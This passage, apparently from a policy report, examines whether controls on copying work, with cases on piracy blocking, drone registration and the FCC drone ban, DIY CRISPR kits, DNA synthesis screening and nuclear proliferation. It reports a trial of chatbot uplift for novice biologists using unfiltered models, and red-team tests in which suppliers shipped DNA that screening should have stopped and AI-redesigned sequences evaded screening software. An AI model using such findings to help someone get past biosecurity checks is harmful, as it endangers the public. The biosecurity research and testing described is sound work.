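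Governments that cannot close a foreign site can make internet providers block it. One method is to stop the provider's lookup service from turning the site's name into the address a computer needs to reach it. The site stays online, and users can still reach it through another lookup service or a copy under a new name. According to Aguiar and colleagues, studies of blocking in the Netherlands by Joost Poort and colleagues and in Britain by Brett Danaher and others found only limited reductions in piracy. In Britain, blocking one site did little, while blocking many at once did more. This fits the German evidence. If one site disappears, its users can move to the next most popular one, but if most of the familiar sites disappear together, they have to search for longer, and some give up.

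### Size and duration of the effects

| Event | Comparison | Change in copying | Change in sales | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish law, 2009 (Adermon and Liang) | Norway and Finland | Internet traffic down 16% | Music up 36% | Six months, then almost gone |
| French HADOPI law, 2009 (Danaher and colleagues) | Five European countries | Not estimated | iTunes music up 22–25% | About two years, to May 2011 |
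| French HADOPI law (Arnold and colleagues) | Users who thought detection more or less likely | No significant effect of perceived risk | Not estimated | One survey, May 2012 |
| Megaupload closure, 2012 (Danaher and Smith) | Countries that used it less | Not estimated | Digital film revenue up 6.5–8.5% | 18 weeks |
| Megaupload closure, 2012 (Peukert and colleagues) | Films not on the site | Not estimated | Cinema takings better for the widest releases, worse for the smallest | Rest of the films' runs in 2012 |
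| kino.to closure, 2011 (Aguiar and colleagues) | France, Italy and the United Kingdom | Visits to piracy sites down 4.5% | Little sign of a change | Six months |

The industry was involved in the two studies that report the clearest lasting gains. The four largest record companies supplied the French iTunes data, and IFPI, their trade body, paid Danaher to present the results and write a non-technical version. Three film studios supplied the Megaupload data on condition of anonymity, though Danaher and Smith state that the studios had no control over the findings. Companies that hold the only good sales data can choose which researchers get it, even if they never interfere with a result.

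Industry money doesn't explain all the positive findings. The study of the Swedish law found the largest increase in music sales, and its funding came from a Swedish research foundation and a university centre, although IFPI supplied the sales data. The study covered a long enough period to show that most of the gain disappeared. The Megaupload sales study stopped after 18 weeks, so it could have missed a similar decline. Danaher and colleagues thought the French gain might have been shrinking towards the end of their two-year study period, but could not tell. According to Aguiar and colleagues, studies of stricter laws in six countries, including the United States, France and Britain, found no lasting effect on cinema revenue.

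Most people who copied seem to have carried on. Piracy in Sweden fell by a little over a third even on a generous estimate, and former kino.to users still made nearly three-quarters as many visits to piracy sites as before. The people who stopped were probably those who cared least or worried most, although only the German study followed individuals, and it didn't ask them why. Losing fewer of these casual users to piracy for half a year makes a real financial difference to a record company, but the measures at most changed where a determined user looked for a particular film or album.

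## Compliance counts: registration and tracking of consumer drones

A consumer drone usually has four propellers and needs constant correction to stay in the air. Its flight controller, a small circuit board, reads gyroscopes and accelerometers hundreds of times a second, calculates how the aircraft is tilting and adjusts the speed of each motor. Sensors like these were once expensive aerospace parts, but prices fell sharply when phone makers began buying them by the hundred million, along with tiny cameras, satellite-positioning chips and light lithium batteries. The model-aircraft trade already sold small electric motors. Hobbyists wrote flight software such as ArduPilot and gave it away, so a newcomer did not have to pay the first-copy cost of the hardest part.

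Each extra drone still costs a few hundred dollars, but it can be built from common parts, which is one of the conditions that make a restriction likely to fail. Older export rules for missiles did not help. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement that seven governments announced in 1987, puts its strictest controls on missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. A typical camera drone weighs about a kilogram or less and flies a few kilometres, so thresholds low enough to cover it would also have covered toys.

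American regulators instead tried to make drone owners identifiable and, more recently, to control where drones come from.

### Registration and Taylor v. Huerta

In late 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) worried that "hundreds of thousands" of new drones would be flown over the holidays. According to the National Law Review, it ordered hobbyists to register aircraft weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds (250 grams to 25 kilograms). *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*, from Iowa State's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, explains that registration cost $5 and that failing to register could mean up to three years in prison.

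John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist, sued over the registration rule. A 2012 law barred the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft, and the D.C. Circuit held in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta* (2017) that the agency had no authority to make him register. Congress restored the rule that December (D.C. Circuit, 2018). Hobbyists were exempt for about seven months because of the 2012 law, not because drones spread easily.

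Drones are harder to count than registrations. The table compares April 2025 registrations with the FAA's forecast of the number of drones for that year. Both figures come from *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by ASSURE, a university research alliance sponsored by the FAA.

| Type of use | Registrations | FAA forecast, low | FAA forecast, central | Registrations as a share of the forecast |
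|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recreational | 456,169 | 583,200 | 1,847,000 | 78% or 25% |
| Commercial | 415,095 | 371,000 | 1,032,000 | 112% or 40% |

None of these percentages is a compliance rate. A hobbyist registers once for all the drones he owns, so the recreational figure counts people, while a commercial operator registers each aircraft. Some registered drones have crashed or are no longer used. The FAA's estimates are also very uncertain. Even for 2023, a year already past, its table puts the recreational fleet at either 557,300 or 1.78 million. ASSURE also noticed a break in the registration figures after December 2022, and thinks the FAA probably changed how it counted.

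Drones under 250 grams don't have to be registered if they are flown purely for fun. Drones this light made up 32% of the 2,187 that ASSURE's sensors detected and could sort by weight, and their share was rising. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market, sells a popular "Mini" series just below the limit. A weight threshold gives manufacturers a reason to build drones that fall below it, and the register then covers less of the fleet without anyone breaking the law.

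### Remote ID

A registration number on a drone's body is of little use to a police officer watching the drone from the ground. The FAA's next major rule, released at the end of 2020, required drones to identify themselves in flight through Remote ID. This signal, usually sent over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, gives the drone's identifying number, position, height and speed, along with the position of the operator or the take-off point. People nearby can pick it up on a compatible phone, but only the FAA can match the number to an owner, and it shares the name with authorised police and security agencies on request. The FAA had also planned to make drones report over the internet, but dropped the idea after public opposition and technical difficulties.

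Owners can comply by buying a drone with Remote ID built in, attaching a separate broadcast module, or flying without either at an approved site. Most had to comply from 16 September 2023, and those who could not had until 16 March 2024, according to Unmanned Airspace's *GAO calls for action to improve drone identification in the national airspace*.

In April 2025, thirteen months after the later deadline, 50% of commercial registrations and 31% of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment. ASSURE suspects the true share is higher, because most operators seem to prefer new drones, which come with the equipment built in, and the register lags behind their purchases. But the figures leave out people who never registered, and they probably comply with Remote ID less often than people who did.

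A narrower count by Rupprecht Law, an aviation law firm, found that 4,612 registered aircraft from DJI and three other makers, or 62% of a group of only about 7,500, appeared not to comply. The count relies on manufacturers' declarations and registration records, so it can't show which drones were broadcasting.

### What the sensors can detect

Measuring flights directly avoids some of these problems. ASSURE used Remote ID receivers in Daytona Beach, Florida, and around four Indiana cities, and analysed 5,171 flights between November 2023 and November 2024. The receivers could detect only drones that were broadcasting Remote ID, so the study's data cannot be used to estimate how many owners ignored the rule. The researchers also could not get access to the large hub airports they most wanted to study.

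The results therefore describe people who already obeyed at least one rule, and many of them seem to have broken others. Drones must generally stay below 400 feet. Of 6,037 flights with altitude data, about 22% went higher, and 13% reached 500 feet or more. Some of these were legal, because commercial operators may fly higher near tall buildings and others may have had special permission. High flights were more common with the models hobbyists buy than with the expensive models businesses use.

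ASSURE reports that the high flights stopped at about 1,640 feet, the default maximum in a DJI app. Very few flights came near that height, so the setting may have stopped few people from flying higher. The cutoff may therefore be only weak evidence that factory settings restrain people more effectively than laws do.

Near airports, operators usually need permission, which the FAA often grants through an automated system. Embry-Riddle's *Most Drones in Controlled Airspace Lack FAA Approval* describes an earlier study that compared drone detections from August and September 2019 with the system's records. Only 19 of 271 flights, or 7%, matched an approval. Some of the other 93% may have been legal, since some operators hold separate waivers that the system doesn't record. ASSURE found a similar gap five years later but could not determine how much of it came from waivers and how much from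 unauthorised flying.

*Drones* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the tribal, state and local police agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID. Organisations representing the police told GAO that the FAA had not explained how officers could use it. GAO interviewed selected groups rather than a representative sample, but it did so around the time the rule came fully into force. ASSURE adds that the country still had no unified network of receivers, so the rule could help to catch offenders only where someone was receiving the drones' signals.

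### Incidents near airports and prisons

The number of harmful flights matters more than the number of missing registrations. The FAA receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, mostly from pilots and members of the public. These reports can overcount drones, because a pilot may mistake a bird or a balloon for one. They can also undercount them, since earlier research at Embry-Riddle, an aviation university, found that even skilled pilots approaching a runway usually can't see a drone in their airspace, especially one that is hovering.

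Collisions leave better evidence, but they are rare. On 30 December 2023, a drone struck a sightseeing helicopter carrying three passengers about 200 feet above the ground at Daytona Beach. The helicopter landed safely with about $60,000 of damage. According to ASSURE, the drone's operator was allegedly filming for a construction company, so this was probably careless commercial flying rather than an attack. ASSURE's receivers monitored the city from February to August 2024 and detected no drones near the collision site.

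The prison service in England and Wales recorded 1,712 drone incidents in the year to March 2025, 43% more than the year before. Part of the increase may come from better detection, and the count excludes deliveries that staff never noticed. Smugglers want to avoid detection and have little reason to register honestly, so a rule that identifies careless hobbyists may hardly affect them.

### DJI's no-fly zones

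For more than a decade, DJI went further than the law required. Its geofencing software compared a drone's position with a map and stopped it from taking off or flying in certain places, such as around major airports, unless the owner obtained an unlock. In January 2025, the company replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that the operator can dismiss. DJI argued that the operator is responsible for flying legally and that regulators could now use Remote ID to enforce the rules themselves.

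One company had restricted most of the country's consumer drones by default and could lift the restrictions with a software update. ASSURE expects more drones to enter protected airspace as a result. Its recordings ended two months before the change, so they provide a baseline but not an estimate of its effect. A later comparison would have to account for growth in commercial flying and for seasonal changes, since ASSURE found peaks around holidays.

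### The action against foreign drones

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has no authority over flying, but almost every drone contains a radio, and a new radio device needs the FCC's authorisation before anyone can sell it in the United States. In December 2025 the agency used that power to create a control point. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to the agency's Covered List of equipment that it considers a national security risk and cannot authorise. The government's stated reasons were that foreign drones could be used to spy on Americans, steal data or attack major events, and that the country needed its own drone industry.

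The agency soon began making exceptions. In January 2026 the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft* (2026) exempted drones that the Pentagon had vetted and drones made in the United States with at least roughly 65% American components by cost. These exemptions run until 1 January 2027, though ChinaTechNews' *FCC Considers Ban on Military-Grade Drones* (2026) reports that the agency wants to extend them to January 2028. Foreign manufacturers can apply for individual approval if they commit to moving production to the United States. National Law Review's *FCC Exempts Drones, Robots and Inverters* (2026) reports that nine foreign-made devices, including drones, received conditional exemptions on 30 October. Dreid's *FCC Adds Exemptions To Drone, Router, Robotics Bans* (2026) reports that the agency added more in November.

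The rules have become stricter for the largest Chinese companies. Since 13 October 2026, the FCC has also refused new devices that contain certain electronic parts from companies named on the list, and online marketplaces have had to display a device's FCC number (Holland & Knight, *FCC Moves To Restrict Foreign-Made Drones While Clearing The Airspace*, 2026). A further proposal would ban imports and sales of foreign "military-grade" drones, including those with thermal cameras, even if the FCC had already authorised them. It drew more than 3,800 comments and was still pending in autumn 2026. DJI and another Chinese manufacturer, Autel, have asked the FCC to reconsider their listing, but the Pentagon opposes their requests (Cole, *Pentagon Opposes DJI, Autel Bid To Revisit FCC Ban*, 2026).

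The law firm Pillsbury notes that models the FCC authorised before 22 December 2025 can stay on the market. In November 2026, Americans could still buy most of the models in the camera-drone guide in Digital Camera World's *DJI drone ban* (2026). A buying guide is much weaker evidence than sales data, but this one is consistent with the rule, which blocks new models and lets people keep flying existing ones.

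The effect of a rule that exempts existing drones could grow fairly quickly if drones wear out or their owners lose interest. ASSURE found that most drones appeared on its sensors within a single month and rarely came back, though some of their owners had probably flown elsewhere. If people replace their drones often, the rule restricts more of the fleet each year. It also applies to manufacturers, importers and shops instead of every owner.

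### Ukraine's workshops and their suppliers

The FCC's rule can keep finished drones out of American shops. It is less clear whether a government can stop people who are determined to build their own, and the war in Ukraine is the largest test so far. Ukraine's Defence Ministry bought more than 1.5 million first-person-view drones in 2024, mostly from domestic suppliers. These are small aircraft that a pilot steers through a camera feed, and many are used once, as weapons. In March 2025 the ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million that year, or more than 12,000 a day. Hundreds of companies make drones in Ukraine, some in small workshops, and volunteers assemble them at home.

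The figure of 4.5 million is a purchasing plan, not a count of drones that reached the front. A government at war and seeking foreign money has reasons to announce large numbers. The biggest firms run assembly lines, so the total also doesn't show how many drones come from small workshops, and it leaves out those that volunteers and army units build for themselves. Even half that number would show that a country can make a useful weapon in huge quantities without a conventional aircraft factory.

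Most of those workshops assemble parts made elsewhere. Chinese factories have supplied a large share of the motors, batteries, flight controllers and cameras, and China also dominates production of the rare-earth magnets inside the motors. The FCC lists many of these components as critical. The supply of parts therefore remains a point of control, but mostly for Beijing.

China has used this power against a single company. In October 2024 it sanctioned Skydio, an American drone maker that had sold to Taiwan. Skydio lost its battery supply and had to limit customers to one battery per drone for several months. Stopping a whole country is harder. China introduced export controls on some drones and drone parts in September 2023, and Ukrainian production kept growing. The same motors and batteries go into hobby aircraft, and a buyer can order them through intermediaries in other countries. Ukrainian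 firms have also begun to make more parts themselves, although they still import many materials.

### Are advanced drones different?

The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) that fears about the spread of military drones were greatly exaggerated. They pointed out that a military drone is only one part of a system that also requires secure communications, an industry able to design the aircraft and fit its sensors and weapons together, and people trained to fly it, maintain it and interpret its sensor data. Even rich countries such as Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt the three types the study covered: surveillance drones, loitering munitions (which circle until they find a target and then crash into it) and advanced combat drones.

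The two extended the argument in a 2019 article on China's attempts to copy American weapons. They wrote that weapons have become harder to copy as they have become more complex, because much of the knowledge is tacit and spread across large organisations.

The war supports their argument about the most advanced aircraft, since neither side has built a large fleet of stealthy combat drones. Russia struggled to produce long-range attack drones in quantity until Iran supplied the much simpler Shahed and helped set up a factory. The organisational part of their argument has also held up well. Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024, and its units need trained pilots, repair shops and frequent software changes to cope with Russian jamming.

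The war in Ukraine has undercut Gilli and Gilli's account of loitering munitions. Ukrainian workshops now make millions of cheap substitutes. These drones have a shorter range than the military models Gilli and Gilli studied, carry less and fail more often, but an army can afford to lose most of them if each costs a few hundred dollars. Gilli and Gilli asked how hard it was to match an advanced product, but the war showed that armies could do much of the same work with a worse one. Ukraine also had an aircraft industry, a wartime budget and foreign allies, so its success is weak evidence about what a small group could do with the same parts.

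## Laboratory trials and supplier tests: CRISPR kits and mail-order DNA

A beginner's gene-editing kit costs $150, less than most camera drones. Unlike a drone, which works out of the box, the kit supplies only a small part of what a biologist needs. Researchers can measure this gap by putting beginners in a laboratory and counting how many succeed.

The kits use CRISPR, a technique adapted from a defence that bacteria use against viruses. Its best-known form combines Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA, with a guide made of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. The guide sticks to the stretch of DNA that matches it, and the enzyme cuts there. The cell then repairs the cut, often with small errors that disable the gene. If the researcher also supplies DNA containing a desired change, the cell may copy that change in during the repair. Older methods required researchers to design a new protein for each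 target, which took skill and time, whereas CRISPR requires only a new guide, which they can order cheaply.

*Germany launches a legal battle against the DIYbio CRISPR-Cas9 kit* (Chardronnet, 2017) reports that The Odin, an American company run by the biohacker Josiah Zayner, crowdfunded more than $70,000 in autumn 2015 to develop a home CRISPR kit. The buyer makes one known change to a harmless laboratory bacterium. If the edit works, the bacteria grow on a plate where unedited ones do not. The kit cannot alter human DNA (*Biohackers Disregard FDA Warning on DIY Gene Therapy*, MIT Technology Review, 2017). The company chooses the organism, the target and the guide, so a buyer can follow the instructions without learning how to make those choices.

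### Three official responses

German law already allowed genetic engineering only in registered laboratories under a qualified supervisor. Officials at the BVL, the country's consumer protection office, told Gizmodo that they met in November to discuss the cheap kits sold online and decided to issue a warning. The warning appeared on 25 January 2017. Anyone who used a kit outside such a laboratory risked a fine of up to €50,000, and up to three years in prison if modified organisms escaped, according to Renewable Carbon's *Biokits with Do-It-Yourself genetic engineering could involve a criminal act*. In North America, the same kits needed no special containment because they were considered harmless.

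Two months later, Bavaria's food safety authority reported finding harmful bacteria in The Odin's kits, and Germany stopped importing them. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control considered the risk of infection low, according to CIDRAP's *ECDC says risk from contaminated CRISPR kits low* (2017). The contamination was a manufacturing fault unrelated to gene editing.

The Odin and another company, Ascendance Biomedical, posted videos of people giving themselves DNA made in the companies' laboratories. In November 2017, after the videos appeared, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Information about self administration gene therapy*, which warns that selling gene therapies for self-administration, or kits to produce them, is illegal. Both companies said they would keep selling. Stanford Law School's *Decoding FDA's Statement on DIY Gene Therapies* explains that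 the agency was applying a position it had held since 1986, which treats human gene therapies like any other unapproved drug. The FDA's statement applied to sellers and did not settle what people could do to themselves.

California followed with *Senate Bill No. 180* (2019), which requires sellers of gene therapy kits to state on their websites and on the package that the kit is not for self-administration. In *Don't change your DNA at home, says America's first CRISPR law*, Regalado doubted that any such kit existed yet.

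It is hard to find a control that the kits weakened. The bacterial kit was always legal in the United States, and it gave nobody the means to make a working gene therapy. Two companies publicly defied the FDA, but the approval rules for gene therapies stayed in force. Germany is the more plausible case, because its law limited where people could do genetic engineering and a kit mailed from America let them do it in a kitchen. Inspectors are unlikely to detect a kitchen experiment, so the expected fine must have been small for anyone who kept quiet. It is unknown how many Germans took the risk, but even if thousands did, they would have gained only the ability to edit a harmless bacterium, which is not what worries governments about biology.

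### A trial with 153 beginners

Governments worry more that a beginner could learn to make a dangerous virus. Making one takes a long series of procedures, most of which no hobby kit covers, and AI chatbots might help with them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help, using harmless materials, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

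Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes, and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The only instruction participants received was safety training and a short course on using chatbots. They were given a goal for each task and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

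Hong and colleagues had registered in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed the three central tasks, from growing cells to producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, and it was far from what people had expected.

| Completed the three central tasks | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
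|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Because so few people finished, the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. If chatbots had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have detected it only about 36% of the time. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes anything from a modest handicap to more than a doubling. This analysis deserves less weight than the registered one because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people finished, but other details also suggest a small benefit. People with chatbots were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers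 tracked, and they grew cells successfully about six days sooner.

The trial was easier than real life in that participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy supplies or join the tasks into one continuous project, and the researchers had simplified some tasks. It was harder in that participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home. The chatbots dated from mid-2025. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks, and newer models built for biology make fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity charity, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies with an obvious interest in the result, funded the trial. They advised on the design but had no authority over it.

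The trial does not show that one in seventeen beginners could make a dangerous virus, because the nine people who succeeded, out of 153, had a laboratory, supplies and separate, simplified tasks. That success rate would be low for a course, but if beginners could make a dangerous virus that often, lack of skill would offer little protection.

### How much skill still protects

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who study weapons programmes, have long argued that public discussion of biological weapons underrates tacit knowledge. An experienced biologist may notice, for example, that a culture looks slightly wrong, a skill beginners learn by working beside someone who has it. Much of the skill also belongs to teams rather than individuals and disappears when a team breaks up. Secrecy adds to the difficulty because a covert group cannot freely recruit specialists or ask outsiders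 for help. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how even the Soviet programme, with its enormous resources, struggled to move production methods from one site to another. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons in the 1990s failed.

These cases are good evidence that materials and documents are not enough. They are weaker evidence about how much the missing skill matters on its own, because the failed programmes were also poorly managed, and Aum made bad choices that better advice might have prevented. The cases also took place before anyone could watch a laboratory technique on video.

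Growing cells depends heavily on tacit knowledge, including sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, so Hong and colleagues expected it to be difficult. Yet 55% of the beginners without chatbots succeeded, as did 69% of those with chatbots. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Apparently, people can learn some tacit knowledge without a teacher, as long as they can see it demonstrated.

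Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, partly for a different reason. They had to choose the right fragments and chemicals, and the chatbots often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. The knowledge they lacked can be written down, so better software could correct these errors. Tacit knowledge may therefore explain less of the low success rate than the trial's headline result suggests.

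People who think the barrier is shrinking point to three developments. Automated laboratories carry out procedures that once required manual skill. Contract research companies run experiments for customers who lack the skill. AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. The article describes a June 2026 open letter whose signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, see "a real possibility" that these knowledge barriers will erode.

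The trial found a wide gap between the chatbots' ability to answer questions and their ability to get a beginner through an experiment. Participants who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. But the trial tested one summer's models with users who had four hours' training, and there is no reason for the gap to stay the same size.

Unlike AI advice, automation and outside services create an opportunity to check customers. A customer who hires a laboratory no longer needs the skill to do the work but does need the laboratory's cooperation, and the company can ask who the customer is. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) announces a programme at Sentinel Bio to secure such services along with physical materials. How well this works will depend on how carefully the services check their customers.

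### Why DNA suppliers became the control point

Biologists publish genetic sequences in open databases, so the information has spread as thoroughly as PGP did. But most laboratories order the DNA itself from a company, which assembles it chemically and posts it to them. In 2002 scientists showed that they could build a virus this way, and within a few years private groups had written software to check orders (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Government guidance came later, followed by conditions on research funding.

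To screen an order, a supplier first compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many of the larger companies follow a common procedure through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who runs a supplier himself, writes that screening takes money and staff, delays some orders and occasionally loses the supplier a sale. A competitor that skips screening may win the order instead.

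A buyer with bad intentions needs only one careless supplier, so the least careful company's screening matters more than the industry average. But a shipment of dangerous DNA, unlike a leaked file, is useful only to someone who physically has it and knows how to use it.

Tests suggest that screening has caught much less than it should. In 2024 Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them DNA that the researchers thought proper screening would have stopped. The test shows that a determined expert could get past the screening then in place. It is weaker evidence about beginners, who would not have known what to order or how to behave like a normal customer. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported that some screening programs missed many sequences that AI had redesigned. After the tests, the software's makers issued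 updates that caught most of them.

Testers usually withhold the names of suppliers and the details of what got through. Monrad and colleagues make this part of their strategy, aiming for enough uncertainty that nobody can easily tell which company might let an order pass. Their other aims for 2030 include having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and having 90% recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if suppliers meet the first target, up to a fifth might still not screen both. Monrad and colleagues also concede that AI and new laboratory methods could one day make screening less reliable than they had hoped.

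### Machines that print DNA

Benchtop synthesisers let a laboratory make DNA itself instead of ordering it. This saves a busy laboratory days of waiting, but it is a problem for regulators because there is no order for a supplier to see. The machines could move DNA synthesis from a company's premises to the user's own equipment, roughly as Gnutella did with Napster's index.

But a synthesiser, unlike Gnutella, is a complicated machine that needs a steady supply of chemicals and comes from an identifiable manufacturer, which can build the check into it. To qualify under new American rules, a machine must refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorised, with narrow exceptions for working offline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

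The rules apply only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many already in use, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in *Science*. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines. The American rule on foreign drones also exempts existing models, but hobbyists seem to replace drones quickly, whereas a laboratory may keep a working instrument for a decade. Monrad and colleagues know of no one who works full-time on securing these machines.

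### The rules in late 2026

In April 2024 the White House told scientists with federal life-science grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. The suppliers certified their own compliance. A May 2025 executive order called for a revised or new framework. The White House issued it on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and it will take full effect in October 2027.

According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the main changes include having the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) test suppliers and their screening programs instead of relying on their word. Suppliers must verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against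 the whole university. Tying the rules to research grants lets the government reach thousands of scientists through a few hundred institutions that cannot afford to lose the money.

Anyone who does not take federal research money is outside the policy. That includes private companies and hobbyists, and presumably most people who would want DNA for an attack. Some will still be screened, because a supplier with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to. NIST's duties also depend on money that Congress has not guaranteed, and a later president could change the policy.

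A law could cover the whole market. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in January 2026 that would direct the Commerce Department to make all gene synthesis providers screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House also has a bill, and in November NTI was still urging Congress to combine the two. Unusually for an industry facing regulation, major suppliers support legislation, because companies that already pay for screening want their competitors to pay for it too. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the risks.

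Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. The European Union may go further. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act, which includes gene synthesis screening, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). But formal negotiations had barely begun by June 2026, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*. National governments agreed a position that month on a companion directive, but it deals with modified microorganisms and organ transplants.

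Foreign suppliers that want to sell to American universities will have to meet the American standard, so Hopkins thinks access to that market could spread screening faster than diplomacy would. The incentive is weaker for companies with enough customers elsewhere. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends that Washington bring up screening in its AI talks with Beijing.

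## Comparison cases: nuclear material, drug precursors and home-made guns

The gap between what people can read about and what they can make is much wider for nuclear weapons than for synthetic DNA. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory tested how far someone could get toward a nuclear weapon using only published information.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In spring 1964 the laboratory at Livermore, California, asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, to design a nuclear weapon using only published sources. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment because officials were wondering which country would be the next, or "Nth", to get the bomb. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that gets government records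 declassified, has published the surviving documents.

The physicists could use unclassified reports and the laboratory's computers. They could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, in case a facial expression gave something away. They finished a draft of their final report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the design had a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. According to Dobson, an experienced weapons designer told them that the device would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

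An appendix to their report estimated what a country would need to build the weapon. The largest expense was fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion. The plant to produce it would cost about $60 million, more than half a billion dollars in today's money. Running it would take several hundred people and another $10 million a year.

The appendix assumed a complex that could make five to ten weapons a year, so a country that had paid for one could make more bombs fairly cheaply. But the next country would have to build its own complex, or buy or steal the material, and a restriction on spread depends on the cost to that new holder.

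The experiment is weaker evidence about what a small group could do, because nobody built anything, so it didn't test the tacit knowledge that workers need to make the parts. The physicist who edited the report doubted that any three physicists could have succeeded, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. They also knew a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists at Los Alamos did not. Still, the result suggests governments could not rely on keeping the design secret.

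In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. Control of fissile material probably helped keep the number down, but so did the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the alliances that protected countries without bombs. Kennedy's warning is also weak evidence of what would have happened without controls.

### The Khan network

The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan helped his country overcome the shortage of material by copying enrichment technology. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He took home the names of Urenco's suppliers and designs for its centrifuges, the machines that enrich the uranium. Pakistan then built its own enrichment plant and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

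From the late 1980s, A. Q. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, using workshops and traders in several countries. Inspectors who tracked fissile material could miss this trade because the network was selling machines used to produce such material.

In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later. Libya had assembled only a small number of centrifuges. Iran and North Korea took many years to get enrichment plants running.

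Khan's network weakened controls on nuclear material but did not make nuclear weapons easy to copy. Its known customers were governments, and one of them failed to build a weapon even though it could buy designs and parts and had access to suppliers. By contrast, people needed only a personal computer to use PGP.

### The 1995 methamphetamine shock

Methamphetamine is made from chemicals called precursors. In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine in the country. By then the DEA could cancel a chemical distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) studied the effects, mostly in California, and thought the shutdown was probably the largest supply shock in the history of American illegal drug markets.

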